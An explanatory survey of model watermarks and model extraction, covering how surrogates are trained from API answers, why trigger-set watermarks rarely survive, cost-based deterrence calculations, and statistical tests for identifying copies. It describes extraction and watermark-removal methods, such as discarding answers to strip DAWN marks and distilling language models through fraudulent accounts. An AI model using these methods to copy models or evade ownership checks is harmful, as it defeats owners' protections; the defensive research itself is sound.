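# Model watermarks that survive extraction, and extraction cost as a deterrent to model theft

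## Model extraction and why ordinary watermarks do not survive it

In model extraction, someone who can only query a machine learning model makes a copy of it. The copier sends inputs to the model, usually through an API (an interface that lets a company sell a model's answers while keeping the model on its own servers), records the answers, and trains a new model on them. Researchers call the original the victim model and the copy the surrogate. The victim's owner paid for data, computing and skilled labour, and the copier hopes to get the result for a fraction of the cost.

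One response open to the owner is to watermark the model. A watermark is a secret pattern deliberately built into a model's behaviour, such as a fixed wrong answer to one odd picture. An owner who suspects that a rival's model is a copy can test it for the same pattern. The watermark does not prevent copying, but it may help the owner recognise a copy and may deter people who expect to be caught. Both uses depend on the watermark reappearing in the surrogate, and ordinary watermarks mostly do not.

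### How extraction works

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) was an early demonstration of model extraction against the online services of BigML and Amazon Machine Learning. The basic procedure is still the same.

The thief begins by gathering inputs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) sorts attacks by the source of these inputs. Some thieves have data similar to the victim's training data, some use data from another domain, and some have no real data and must generate it. Inputs that poorly match the training data are often good enough. In *Neural Honeytrace*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) attacked five watermarked classifiers of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using pictures from a different collection. Plain extraction gave surrogates with 83 to 89 percent accuracy,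 against 90 to 91 percent for the victims.

Next the thief sends each input to the victim and records the answer. A hard label is only the chosen class ("cat"). Soft labels are the full list of class probabilities (cat 0.81, dog 0.12, and so on). Soft labels carry more information per query, according to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), so extraction takes fewer queries with them, though a thief who can send more queries can still use hard labels. Tramèr and colleagues found that harmful extraction was still possible when the victim withheld the probabilities as a countermeasure.

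The thief then trains the surrogate. Xu and colleagues write this as finding the surrogate F that minimises the average of L(F(X), Y), where X is the thief's inputs, Y is the victim's answers to them, and L measures the discrepancy between the two models' answers. The victim enters this formula only through Y, so the answers it would have given to inputs the thief never sent have no influence on the surrogate. This is why ordinary watermarks do not survive extraction.

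In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran twelve extraction attacks on graph neural networks, which make predictions about items in a network, such as products that customers buy together. Most attacks finished within minutes. With medium query budgets, the strongest attacks exceeded 90 percent fidelity (the share of test inputs on which surrogate and victim agree) on most of the ten networks tested.

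With language models, the thief sends prompts and gets back text. Researchers in this area usually call the victim the teacher and the surrogate the student. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, assume the thief sees no probabilities. In their attack experiments, the teacher is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the student starts as an existing Llama model with 8 billion, and the thief is usually limited to 1,000 queries. The student therefore usually handles language already, and the teacher's responses train it further.

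Extraction differs from copying a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Someone who copies the weight file gets the victim model itself, including every secret behaviour the owner put into it. A surrogate has its own weights, and Zhao and colleagues point out that two models can agree on ordinary queries and still respond differently to an owner's secret inputs.

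Extraction differs from ordinary distillation in lacking the model owner's permission. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), and *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes it as the mechanism underlying extraction. Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) mentions authorised distillation to make smaller versions of flagship models or to adapt models to fields such as the life sciences. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three rival laboratories of extracting the company's Claude models through fraudulent accounts, also calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method. A watermark found in a student can therefore show, at best, that the student learned from the teacher, and whether it was allowed to depends on the contract.

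### The trigger-set watermark

Most later work adapts, or is compared with, the design that Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) presented in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*. They collected 100 abstract images and gave each a randomly chosen class, so that one meaningless pattern, for example, was labeled "automobile". Secret inputs like these, together with the owner's chosen answers, make up a trigger set. The researchers then trained an image classifier on its normal data, adding two trigger images to every batch.

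Large networks have spare capacity, and the classifier memorised the odd answers with no visible loss of accuracy on its real task. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on the triggers from the start gave the chosen answer to all 100 of them and classified 93.81 percent of ordinary test images correctly. An unmarked model scored 93.42 percent on the test images and 7 percent on the triggers, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten classes.

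Triggers can take forms other than abstract art. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes schemes that add meaningful content to ordinary training images, schemes that add noise, and schemes that use images unrelated to the task.

To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the trigger inputs and counts how many of its answers match the chosen ones. An independent model, one that never learned from the victim, will match a few by chance. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 triggers with random labels. With ten classes, an independent model would match about 5. The paper's stricter rule requires at least 14 matches, which an independent model would reach about three times in 10,000.

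Counting matches is not enough to prove ownership, because anybody could study a finished model, note some of its stranger answers, and present them as a watermark. Adi and colleagues prevent this by having the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to the triggers and labels in advance. The owner can reveal them later but cannot change them. The verifier checks that the revealed triggers and labels match the commitment, that the labels are wrong for the inputs, and that the suspect model outputs nearly all of those labels.

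The assumed thief is a customer who buys a trained network and passes it on in breach of the licence. This thief has the weights and might try to remove the watermark with further training. Tests of four versions of this attack allowed the thief as much data and as many training passes as the owner had used. Models that had learned the triggers from the start kept roughly the same trigger accuracy under all four.

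### How extraction loses the mark

A thief who extracts a model does not need to remove its watermark. The thief sends the model ordinary inputs, such as photographs of cats and lorries, and trains a surrogate on the answers. No query comes from the trigger set, so the odd answers that make up the watermark never enter the surrogate's training data. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, observe that the watermark reduces the victim model's accuracy so little because it is separate from the ordinary task, and that the copy does not inherit it for the same reason.

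They give an example small enough to work by hand. A model takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its task is to answer 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1, and 0 otherwise. The owner adds a watermark: answer 1 when x₂ = −1, whatever x₁ may be. No ordinary input has x₂ = −1. The victim is a tiny neural network with this formula:

victim = σ( R(x₁) + 2·R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 2 − 1 )

R leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into 0. σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and its result is above 0.5 exactly when the number is positive. A result above 0.5 counts as the answer 1.

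On ordinary inputs, nothing inside an R is negative, so each R returns its input unchanged and the sum becomes x₁ + 2x₂ − (x₂ + 2) + 2 − 1, or x₁ + x₂ − 1. That is positive exactly when x₁ + x₂ > 1, so the victim does its task. When x₂ = −1, R(x₂) is 0 and R(x₂ + 2) is 1, so the sum becomes x₁ + 0 − 1 + 2 − 1, or x₁. The output, σ(x₁), is above 0.5 for every positive x₁, so the victim predicts 1 for these inputs and the watermark works.

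The thief samples ordinary inputs, collects the victim's predictions and trains a surrogate. It comes out as:

surrogate = σ( 0.96·R(x₁) + 0.54·R(x₂) + 0.54·R(x₂) − 1 )

On ordinary inputs this equals σ(0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1), very close to the victim's σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Their answers differ on only about 3 percent of the square of possible inputs. At x₂ = −1, however, both R(x₂) terms are 0 and the sum is 0.96x₁ − 1, which is at most −0.04, at x₁ = 1. Since σ(−0.04) is about 0.49, the surrogate's answer is 0 for every x₁, and it does not carry the mark.

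| Input (x₁, x₂) | Kind of input | Victim's output | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.6) | ordinary | 0.574, answer 1 | 0.579, answer 1 |
| (0.2, 0.3) | ordinary | 0.378, answer 0 | 0.381, answer 0 |
| (0.5, −1) | trigger | 0.622, answer 1 | 0.373, answer 0 |
| (1, −1) | trigger | 0.731, answer 1 | 0.490, answer 0 |

Between 0 and 1, the victim's two terms in x₂ add up to a straight line of slope 1. Many other combinations give nearly the same line on that interval but differ below 0, and no number of ordinary queries can distinguish them. The neuron carrying the mark, R(x₂ + 2), is also active on every ordinary input, but sharing a neuron with the task does not make the mark survive extraction if the ordinary answers are the same with or without it.

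Jia and colleagues picked the victim's numbers to illustrate the problem, but trained networks behave the same way. They marked a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) by training it to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a small trigger pattern appeared in the image. They measured the watermark success rate as the share of trigger inputs that got the chosen answer, minus that share on an unmarked model. The rate was 99.98 percent on the victim and 0.31 percent on the surrogate, while accuracy on ordinary digits fell only from 99.03 to 98.79 percent. With spoken commands, the success rate fell from 98.67 to 3.55 percent. The thief in these tests was unusually well equipped, with the victim's training inputs and knowledge of its architecture, but even this close a copy lost the mark. Their remedy, entanglement, trains the victim to process triggers and ordinary inputs with the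 same internal features.

### The same failure in 2026

Watermarks on newer kinds of model have the same problem. Poursiami and colleagues tested three hyperdimensional classifiers and conventional neural networks on digits, clothing images, spoken letters and phone sensor readings. A hyperdimensional classifier represents each class as one long vector (10,000 numbers in their case) and assigns an input to the class whose vector it most resembles. The thief had a fifth of the original training split, saw only hard labels, and trained a new surrogate of the same type as the victim.

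Every surrogate failed verification in all three runs of every combination. The surrogates agreed with their victims on 85 to 98.5 percent of test inputs but matched only 2.7 to 9.3 of the 50 triggers on average. The clearest case is the neural network for digits, whose surrogate agreed with it on 98.5 percent of test inputs but matched only 5.0 triggers, exactly the number expected by chance. When the thief instead took that network's weights and trained them further, all 50 triggers still matched.

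*MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the mark in how selected neurons respond to a secret input. The models are spiking neural networks, whose neurons build up an internal charge and fire when it crosses a threshold. The secret input drives each selected neuron above or below its threshold, and the owner reads the resulting pattern as a string of bits. The mark holds up very well against a thief who has the weights. Removing 90 percent of the weights from a language model with 215 million parameters ruined its ability to model language, but all 20 marks tested could still be verified.

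Riaño and colleagues also trained a student on the teacher's normal outputs. It performed the task almost as well as the teacher, with a loss (prediction error) of 2.447 against 2.442. But 53 percent of the watermark bits in its internal neurons were wrong, as were 44 percent of those in an optional second mark on the outputs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They had expected this and do not claim that the watermark detects extraction.

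Results for graph neural networks are slightly less uniform. Zhao and colleagues tested four watermarks on a graph of computer products, and all four verified at 100 percent on the victim model. On the surrogate models, verification fell to 0, 10 and 14.7 percent for three of them, but the fourth, a trigger-based mark, kept 59.2 percent. That figure would count as evidence only if independent models scored well below it on the same triggers. On a second graph, the same mark stayed below 6 percent in all nine combinations of query budget and output type.

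Partial survival of this kind is possible in principle. Xu and colleagues agree that a trigger cannot pass directly into a surrogate whose training data never contains it, but they add that a marked model is often slightly more confident in the owner's chosen class when an ordinary input happens to resemble the trigger. The thief receives these small increases in confidence as part of answers that the thief has good reason to keep.

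## Working out whether a watermark would deter a thief

A thief who knows that a model's watermark survives extraction may still decide that copying is worth the risk. The decision depends on how much the theft saves compared with the likely penalty or the cost of removing the mark.

### The thief's calculation

Someone who wants a model can get one honestly by building it, buying a licence or paying the owner for each query. Let B be the price of the cheapest honest way to get an equally good model. Let E be the extraction cost, which covers queries, inputs, accounts, computing and labour. A thief who has paid E and has a surrogate must then decide what to do about the watermark. Leaving it in carries a chance p of getting caught and losing L, which averages out at p × L. Removing it costs an amount of money R and usually some accuracy, whose value to the thief is A. A rational thief takes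 the cheaper course, so the watermark deters theft when

E + min(pL, R + A) ≥ B

where min stands for the smaller of the two amounts.

As an invented example, suppose that obtaining a model honestly costs $1,000,000, extracting one costs $100,000, and a thief who gets caught loses $1,200,000. In the first two rows of the table, removing the watermark costs more than the expected penalty, so the thief leaves it in.

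| Situation (invented figures) | E | pL | R + A | Total cost of theft | Does theft pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 100,000 | 600,000 | more than pL | 700,000 | yes, it saves 300,000 |
| p = 0.8 | 100,000 | 960,000 | more than pL | 1,060,000 | no |
| p = 0.8, cheap removal | 100,000 | 960,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | yes, it saves 700,000 |
| p = 0.8, cheap removal, extraction ten times dearer | 1,000,000 | 960,000 | 200,000 | 1,200,000 | no |

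The thief in the first three rows saves B − E, or $900,000, before any penalty. The watermark deters this thief only if the expected penalty and the removal cost are both at least that large. The expected penalty is large enough only if p is at least 0.75, and if L were below $900,000, even certain detection would not be enough. In the last row, extraction alone costs as much as obtaining a model honestly, so theft would save nothing even without a watermark.

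The inequality assumes that a thief who removes the mark can't be caught. But the owner may have other evidence, such as a second watermark or records of the thief's queries. If the thief still has a chance q of getting caught after removing the mark, the price of removal becomes R + A + qL. In the third row, theft stops being profitable once q reaches about 0.58, so an owner whose mark is easy to remove can still deter theft with enough other evidence.

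Deterrence also depends on the thief's own estimate of p rather than its actual value. However well a watermark survives, it won't deter a thief who doesn't suspect it is there, so an owner who wants deterrence has to announce that the model is watermarked while keeping the triggers secret.

Multiplying p by L treats an even chance of losing $1,200,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $600,000. A cautious company would consider the gamble worse, so a smaller p would deter it. A company with few assets can go bankrupt instead of paying, so its L is no larger than what it owns. Some people would copy a model but never pay B for one. They compare the cost of theft with what the copy is worth to them, and if the copy is worth only $80,000, an extraction cost of $100,000 is enough to deter them.

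### Raising the cost during the theft or after it

A surviving watermark raises the second term of the inequality, which the thief faces once the surrogate exists. Other defences raise E during the theft. One, by Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot, makes clients solve a computing puzzle before they get an answer. In a blog post, they contrast raising the cost during the theft with detecting the theft afterwards, as watermarking does. They suggest that an owner could also raise the cost by charging more for queries that leak more about the training data.

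Raising the cost of extraction by $100,000 always adds $100,000 to the thief's bill, but raising the expected penalty by the same amount may add nothing, because the thief can remove the watermark instead. In the third row of the table, the owner could raise p from 0.8 to 1 without changing the thief's decision. However, more expensive queries also burden honest customers, while a good watermark affects them very little.

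The two approaches can also reinforce each other. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) proposes a watermark for prediction APIs that is explicitly intended as a deterrent. The API gives wrong answers to a tiny fraction of queries, and a surrogate that learns those answers carries the mark. A thief who cannot tell which answers are wrong can still remove much of the watermark by discarding a large share of all the answers, but must then collect more inputs and send more queries to keep the surrogate accurate. Anything that makes queries or inputs expensive therefore raises R as well as E. Szyller and colleagues also found that a thief could remove the mark without losing accuracy if they had unlimited natural data, but not if their data was limited.

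### Thieves who fit the calculation badly

If the owner cannot sue the thief or impose any other loss, L is zero. The expected penalty is then also zero, however reliable the watermark is, and only a high E can deter the thief. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the think tank Center for New American Security on Chinese companies' extraction of American models, describes resellers who come close to this case. These resellers, called transfer stations, sell unauthorised access to American APIs. They often operate where enforcement is uneven and can start again under a new company name. When Microsoft sued the operators of one such service in December 2024, the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

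One reseller, CloseAI, expects to lose accounts and lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. A developer who buys access through such a reseller presumably covers the bans through a higher price, which adds modestly to E. Whether courts, sanctions or lost business can make L large for companies like these depends more on enforcement than on watermarks.

A thief may also want speed more than savings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the honest route takes a year longer and each month of delay costs the thief $100,000 in lost sales. The honest route then costs $2,200,000 in all. With E at $100,000 and L at $1,200,000, theft pays even if detection is certain. The think-tank report gives an example of how much speed can matter. Anthropic released a new model during an extraction campaign that it attributes to the Chinese company MiniMax, and within 24 hours nearly half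 of the campaign's traffic had been redirected to the new model.

Some thieves cannot buy the honest alternative at its usual price. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that a laboratory may have more money than it can spend on computing because it cannot get the chips. Querying somebody else's model is then one of the few ways to get more computing, and the laboratory pays only for what it uses. B may be far higher for such a laboratory than the same work would cost an American company, and it may be lower for a large Chinese technology firm than for a small one. Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* predicts that losing access to distillation would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent laboratories most because large firms have valuable data of their own.

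Some thieves never release the copy. A company might extract a document classifier and use it only on its own files. The owner can't query that copy, so p is close to zero even if the watermark survives perfectly. Szyller and colleagues leave this kind of thief out of their analysis because, they argue, a thief who sells access to the copy does more damage to the owner's business. They may be right about the damage, but a private copy can still be useful to a thief. RAND's *Model Extraction* notes that attackers can practise on a stolen model to find weaknesses before they target the original.

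### What theft saves in practice

RAND describes extraction as producing a copycat "at a fraction of the original cost", and several experiments seem to support this. Three of them involve encoders, models that turn an input into a list of numbers for other models to use. *SSLGuard* (2022) puts the cost of training one image encoder from scratch at $5,713.92 and of stealing it at $72.49. Of the $72.49, $50 pays for 50,000 queries at $1 per thousand.

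In *StolenEncoder* (2022), stealing a commercial encoder with 5,000 queries cost $16, whereas using it legitimately, by building and testing classifiers through its paid API, cost $931.60. Tramèr and colleagues had written in 2016 that extraction undermines a provider's business if it costs a user less than the normal per-query charges. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) copied commercial text encoders for under $300 each. Copying OpenAI's model cost about $88 for the API's answers and up to $198 for computing.

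These prices leave out substantial costs on both sides. The $5,713.92 covers only the computing for one successful training run, not salaries or failed attempts. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a study of models taken from mobile apps, estimates that a team of five engineers costs $725,000 a year. The thief's figures omit the work of finding suitable inputs and getting the attack to run.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) questions whether extraction is cheap once the cost of the inputs is included. It divides the cost of a model into collecting data, labelling it and training on it. It counts extraction aimed at accuracy as successful if the thief gets a model as accurate as the owner's for less than the owner spent. The thief's queries must therefore cost less in total than the owner's training examples.

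In the paper's CIFAR-10 example, the owner's labels cost about $2,400 at a commercial labelling service. A thief with no suitable pictures can use data-free extraction, in which a second network generates the inputs, but this takes about 20 million queries. The thief would break even at $0.00012 per query. At the rate *SSLGuard* used, $1 per thousand queries, the thief would pay $20,000, more than eight times the cost of the labels. With well-chosen inputs, a thief who needs only 3,000 queries could pay up to $0.80 for each.

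The number of queries a thief needs depends on what data they already have. According to the paper, a thief with only 5 percent of the in-distribution data (pictures of the kind the victim was built to classify) can still extract a model on a reasonable budget at current labelling prices. If the surrogate is less accurate than the victim, the calculation should count the difference as a loss to the thief.

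Surrogates in the experiments did about equally well whether they learned from the victim's soft labels, its hard labels, or the true labels that came with the pictures. A thief with in-distribution data could have got about the same result by paying people to label the pictures. The victim serves mainly as a source of labels, hence the paper's title.

For this thief, building the model honestly and stealing it require the same pictures, which the thief already has, and much the same training. B and E differ mainly in the price of labels. Labelling CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures costs about $2,400 through the labelling service, or $50 through the API at $1 per thousand. The theft saves about $2,350, which a very small expected penalty would cancel. A thief without such data would save more if extraction worked, because B would then include collecting the pictures, but the 20 million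 queries make E large as well. If these figures were typical, an owner would need much less deterrence than the usual talk of cheap copies implies.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) accept in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* that older attacks were wasteful, but show that a thief without in-distribution data can do much better. Their thief uses public pictures from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, instead of inventing them, and favours categories whose names are close in meaning to the victim's classes. To save computing, the surrogate trains on small versions of the pictures before full-sized ones. With 100,000 queries, the surrogate reached 94.37 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.97 percent for the victim and 40.61 percent for data-free extraction with 20 million queries.

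At $1 per thousand, those 100,000 answers cost $100. This result removes much of the reason to think E is high for a thief without the right data, at least where the victim classifies everyday objects and the API returns full probabilities. Public photographs would presumably be a poorer substitute for medical scans. Even on CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes are everyday things, the best surrogate made from public pictures scored 74.94 percent, below the victim's 77.33.

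Inputs are a similar problem for language models. Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that getting the prompts is often the hardest part of making a training set from another model's outputs. After training on the outputs, the developer must still generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at a task. According to Interconnects, outputs from a strong teacher also sometimes make a student worse, so using them well takes research. All this labour and computing belongs in E, because extraction replaces only part of an honest developer's work.

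The student may also fall short of the "equally good" model that the inequality assumes. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that imitation transfers a teacher's answers but not its ability to recover from mistakes, which long tasks require. It still treats the protection this gives leading companies as an open question. The think-tank report instead infers from firms' conduct that extraction is worthwhile, since well-funded firms in a harsh market would otherwise be making a remarkable mistake. Their conduct is reasonable evidence that some firms expect to gain, but a firm might also run a small campaign as an experiment. Interconnects interprets DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude as an experiment and considers MiniMax's 13 million more significant.

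No single pair of values for B and E therefore applies to every thief. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) similarly argues that, at least for defences that alter a model's outputs, whether a defence works is undefined until somebody specifies what the attacker can do. An owner has to identify the likely thief first, then estimate what data, skills and computing power that thief already has.

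### Games between owner and thief

The owner chooses how heavily to mark the model, the thief chooses how hard to attack the mark, and each choice depends on the other. The inequality treats both as fixed. *A Game Between the Defender and the Attacker* (Huang and Wu, 2025) analyses these choices for trigger-set watermarks and provides the closest economic model to the problem here.

The owner, Alice, chooses α, the proportion of trigger examples in the model's training. The attacker, Bob, chooses β, the intensity of the attack. Each player's payoff is a reward minus a fixed initial cost and a running cost that grows with α or β. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) divides costs in the same way for a different kind of attack, in which someone alters inputs to fool a model. With the symbols simplified, Bob's payoff is

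−I − βC − (k(α + β) + 1 − s)P + sG

I is the initial cost and C sets the running cost. The attack's success rate is s, G is the gain from success, and P is the loss from failure. The term k(α + β) represents the damage that marking and attacking do to the model's ordinary performance. In the inequality, βC corresponds to R, and kβP to A.

A little algebra shows when Bob prefers a strong attack β₂ to a mild one β₁:

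(s₂ − s₁)(G + P) > (β₂ − β₁)(C + kP)

The left side is the improvement in Bob's chance of success times the difference for him between succeeding and failing. The right side is the extra running cost and damage. With invented values of $600,000 for G, $300,000 for P, $400,000 for C and 0.5 for k, and with β rising from 0.2 to 0.7, the right side is $275,000. If the strong attack raises the success rate from 0.3 to 0.8 against a light watermark, the left side is $450,000 and Bob chooses the strong attack. If a heavy watermark limits that increase to 0.2, the left side is only $180,000 and the mild attack is better for him.

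Marking heavily costs Alice money and makes her model less accurate, so she may want to do it only when she expects a strong attack. Bob attacks hard only when he expects a light mark. If so, no fixed pair of choices is stable, because one player always wants to change. In Huang and Wu's solution, each player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between options. In the example, the strong attack gains Bob $175,000 against a light mark and loses him $95,000 against a heavy one, so he is indifferent when Alice marks lightly about 35 percent of the time.

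The initial cost I is the same whatever Bob does, so it cancels out of every comparison. Bob already has a model to attack, and the game gives him no option of buying one honestly. An owner can therefore use the game to help with R and A, but not to work out whether a higher extraction cost would have prevented the theft. The game also has no separate term for a legal penalty.

*Audit Games* (2013) is closer to p and L because it models inspection and punishment. A defender such as a hospital commits to a policy for auditing access to records, and an employee who might misuse them responds to that policy. Harsh punishment also hurts the defender. Similarly, a model owner must pay to test suspects and to sue, and a thief who doubts that the owner will spend the money will expect a small pL.

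In *The Distillation Game* (2026), the provider likewise moves first, choosing how to alter a model's outputs within a set limit. The student then makes the best use of those outputs, and the paper measures the result in capability. *Model Privacy* (2025) gives a statistical analysis of the owner's trade-off between useful answers and protection. Neither paper includes the cost of obtaining a model honestly, so neither can establish whether theft is more profitable.

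*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it for many actors. The paper is about keeping dangerous AI capabilities from untrustworthy actors, but its reasoning also applies to theft. Raising costs changes the decisions only of those who were close to indifferent. In the first example above, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 adds $360,000 to the expected penalty. That would deter a thief who stood to save $300,000, but a thief with the same costs and an honest alternative priced at $2,000,000 would still save $940,000.

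## Setting the test that identifies a copy

A thief's chance of getting caught depends partly on the test the owner runs on a suspect model. The owner should fix this test before embedding a watermark, because it determines how much of the mark has to survive extraction. Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and an independent model gives the owner's chosen answer to one trigger in ten by luck. With 100 triggers, an owner who accepts a 5 percent risk of accusing an innocent developer needs at least 16 matches, while one who accepts only a 1 in 1,000 risk needs at least 21. If surrogates give the chosen answer to 19 percent of triggers, they will usually reach the 16-match threshold but fall short of 21.

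### From secret key to verdict

The owner first draws a trigger set or secret key at random and keeps a record of it that nobody can alter later. The owner then measures how often independent models match by chance, and uses that rate and the accepted risk of a false accusation to set a threshold for a fixed number of queries. The owner queries the suspect model only after setting the threshold, and accepts the result whether or not it identifies a copy.

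Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, worked out such a threshold for language models trained to phrase their conclusions in secret sentence patterns when answering questions in one subject, such as mathematics. From unmarked control models, they estimated that at most 2.95 percent of an independent model's answers would fit a pattern. This is an upper confidence limit, not the plain average, since a few controls can score low by luck. For 100 questions and an accepted risk of 1 in 1,000, they calculated the threshold as

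100 × 0.0295 + √(100/2 × ln 1,000) = 2.95 + 18.6 ≈ 21.5

which rounds up to 22, and they required more than 22 matches.

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is easy to use but overestimates the probability that an innocent model will produce many matches by chance. Adding up the exact probabilities, with the same 2.95 percent, gives a threshold of only 10 matches. An owner who uses the simple formula therefore needs a watermark more than twice as strong.

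Running the whole test on a few independent models is a useful check, but it cannot establish a very low false positive rate. If none of ten independent models passes, the true rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To support a claim that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, an owner would need to test about 3,000 such models and have none pass.

Keys are much cheaper to produce than models. *Watermark Basins* describes a test that scores the suspect model against the real key and against many decoy keys that the owner never used. If M is the number of decoys, the p-value is

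(1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / (M + 1)

If a model is not a copy, the real key is no more likely to rank first than any of the random decoy keys. Reaching a p-value of 0.01 takes 99 decoys, and reaching 0.001 takes 999. This guarantee holds only if the owner drew the real key at random.

Testing a scheme with wrong keys can also show that its threshold is badly placed. *LineageMark* (2026), which studies watermarks read from a model's weights, reports that an existing scheme with a threshold of 0.75 accepted 176 of 200 invalid keys.

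A judge can also set the threshold by making copies and seeing how they score. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, compare three rules for doing this. For the entangled watermark on CIFAR-10, the highest score among independent models gave a threshold of 1.8 percent, the lowest score among copies gave 64 percent, and the average across both groups gave 32.9 percent. They consider the average the most sensible in practice, but Jia and colleagues measured a success rate of only 18.74 percent in the CIFAR-10 surrogates they extracted, so either of the higher thresholds would miss those copies.

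The discrepancy probably arises because Liu and colleagues made their copies by training the victim model further on its own answers. Someone with only API access has to start without the victim's weights, so their copy will usually inherit less of the mark. A judge should make the test copies the way the accused could have made theirs.

### Counting matches from a classifier

Jia and colleagues use a t-test, a standard check of whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. For ten classes, they assume that an independent model matches 10 percent of triggers, although their unmarked models often matched far fewer. At 95 percent confidence, the owner needs about 30 queries if the surrogate's success rate is above 23 percent. Thirty is also the smallest number for which they consider the test's approximation valid. At 18.74 percent, the lowest rate they observed with entanglement,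 the owner needs just under 100 queries. The number of queries needed rises steeply as the success rate approaches 10 percent.

An exact calculation needs no approximation. Suppose the owner sends 100 triggers, independent models match 10 percent of them, and the suspect model matches 19. The probability that an independent model would match 19 or more is

Σ C(100, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 19 to 100

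where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick which k triggers match. Exactly 19 matches has a probability of 0.0026, exactly 20 has 0.0012, and exactly 21 has 0.0005. All the higher counts together add 0.0003. The total is 0.0046, so an independent model would do this well about once in 220 tests. That comfortably meets a 5 percent standard but fails a standard of 1 in 1,000.

The test can also miss a real copy, because the number of matches varies by chance. A surrogate with a long-run success rate of 18.74 percent matches at least 16 of 100 triggers in about 79 percent of tests, but at least 21 in only 32 percent. With 400 triggers, an owner who insists on a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would recognise about 97 percent of such surrogates. More triggers can therefore make up for a weaker mark, provided that the suspect model's operator doesn't notice and block the queries.

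### Counting favoured tokens in text

Watermarks for text usually work through slight preferences among tokens (words or pieces of words). In a common design, the secret key and the preceding tokens select a share γ of the vocabulary as "green", and the marked model picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would. A student trained on its text may pick up a weaker version of the same preference. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, give the usual score for a text of T tokens, G of them green:

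z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance surplus or shortfall. For a model that isn't a copy, a z of 2 is mildly surprising and a z of 4 is very surprising.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, derive a more cautious p-value, again from Hoeffding's inequality:

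p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Here g is the observed share of green tokens and n is the number of tokens tested, each following a different context. Take γ = 0.5 and a student that picks green tokens 52 percent of the time:

| Tokens tested | Green tokens | z | p-value from z | p-value from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 520 | 1.26 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 5,200 | 4.00 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 |

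The same 2-point surplus is weak evidence in 1,000 tokens but strong evidence in 10,000. Under the bound, reaching a p-value of 0.001 at that surplus takes about 8,600 tokens. A 1-point surplus takes four times as many, because the formula squares the surplus.

Pan and colleagues' experiments show the same growth with a mark that a student learned only weakly. The green list depended on the two preceding tokens, and the median p-value fell from 0.002 for samples of 100,000 tokens to about 10⁻⁸ for 300,000 tokens and 10⁻²³ for a million. If the student's weights are public, the owner can save some of this effort by reading the exact probability of a green token in each context instead of sampling.

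Fixing the number of tokens in advance prevents the owner from testing in batches and stopping at the first impressive result. Someone who checks repeatedly at the 5 percent level will accuse more than 5 percent of innocent models. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) offers a test that lets owners stop early. In a simple version with γ = 0.5, the owner starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.04 for every green token and 0.96 for every other token. An innocent model's score has an expected value of 1 throughout, and its chance of reaching 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the owner continues. A student that picks green tokens 52 percent of the time would typically reach that score after about 8,600 tokens.

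### How innocent models test positive

These calculations depend on the assumed chance rate. In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an unmarked ten-class classifier of clothing images on triggers made from abstract pictures, and the classifier matched 12.62 percent of them. At that rate, an independent model would match 19 or more of 100 triggers about once in 23 tests, rather than once in 220 at a chance rate of 10 percent.

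Liu and colleagues found much larger errors with a watermark whose triggers look almost like ordinary pictures. The highest-scoring independent models matched 23 percent of the triggers on CIFAR-10 and 30 percent on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. An owner who assumed a match rate of 10 percent would regularly accuse innocent developers.

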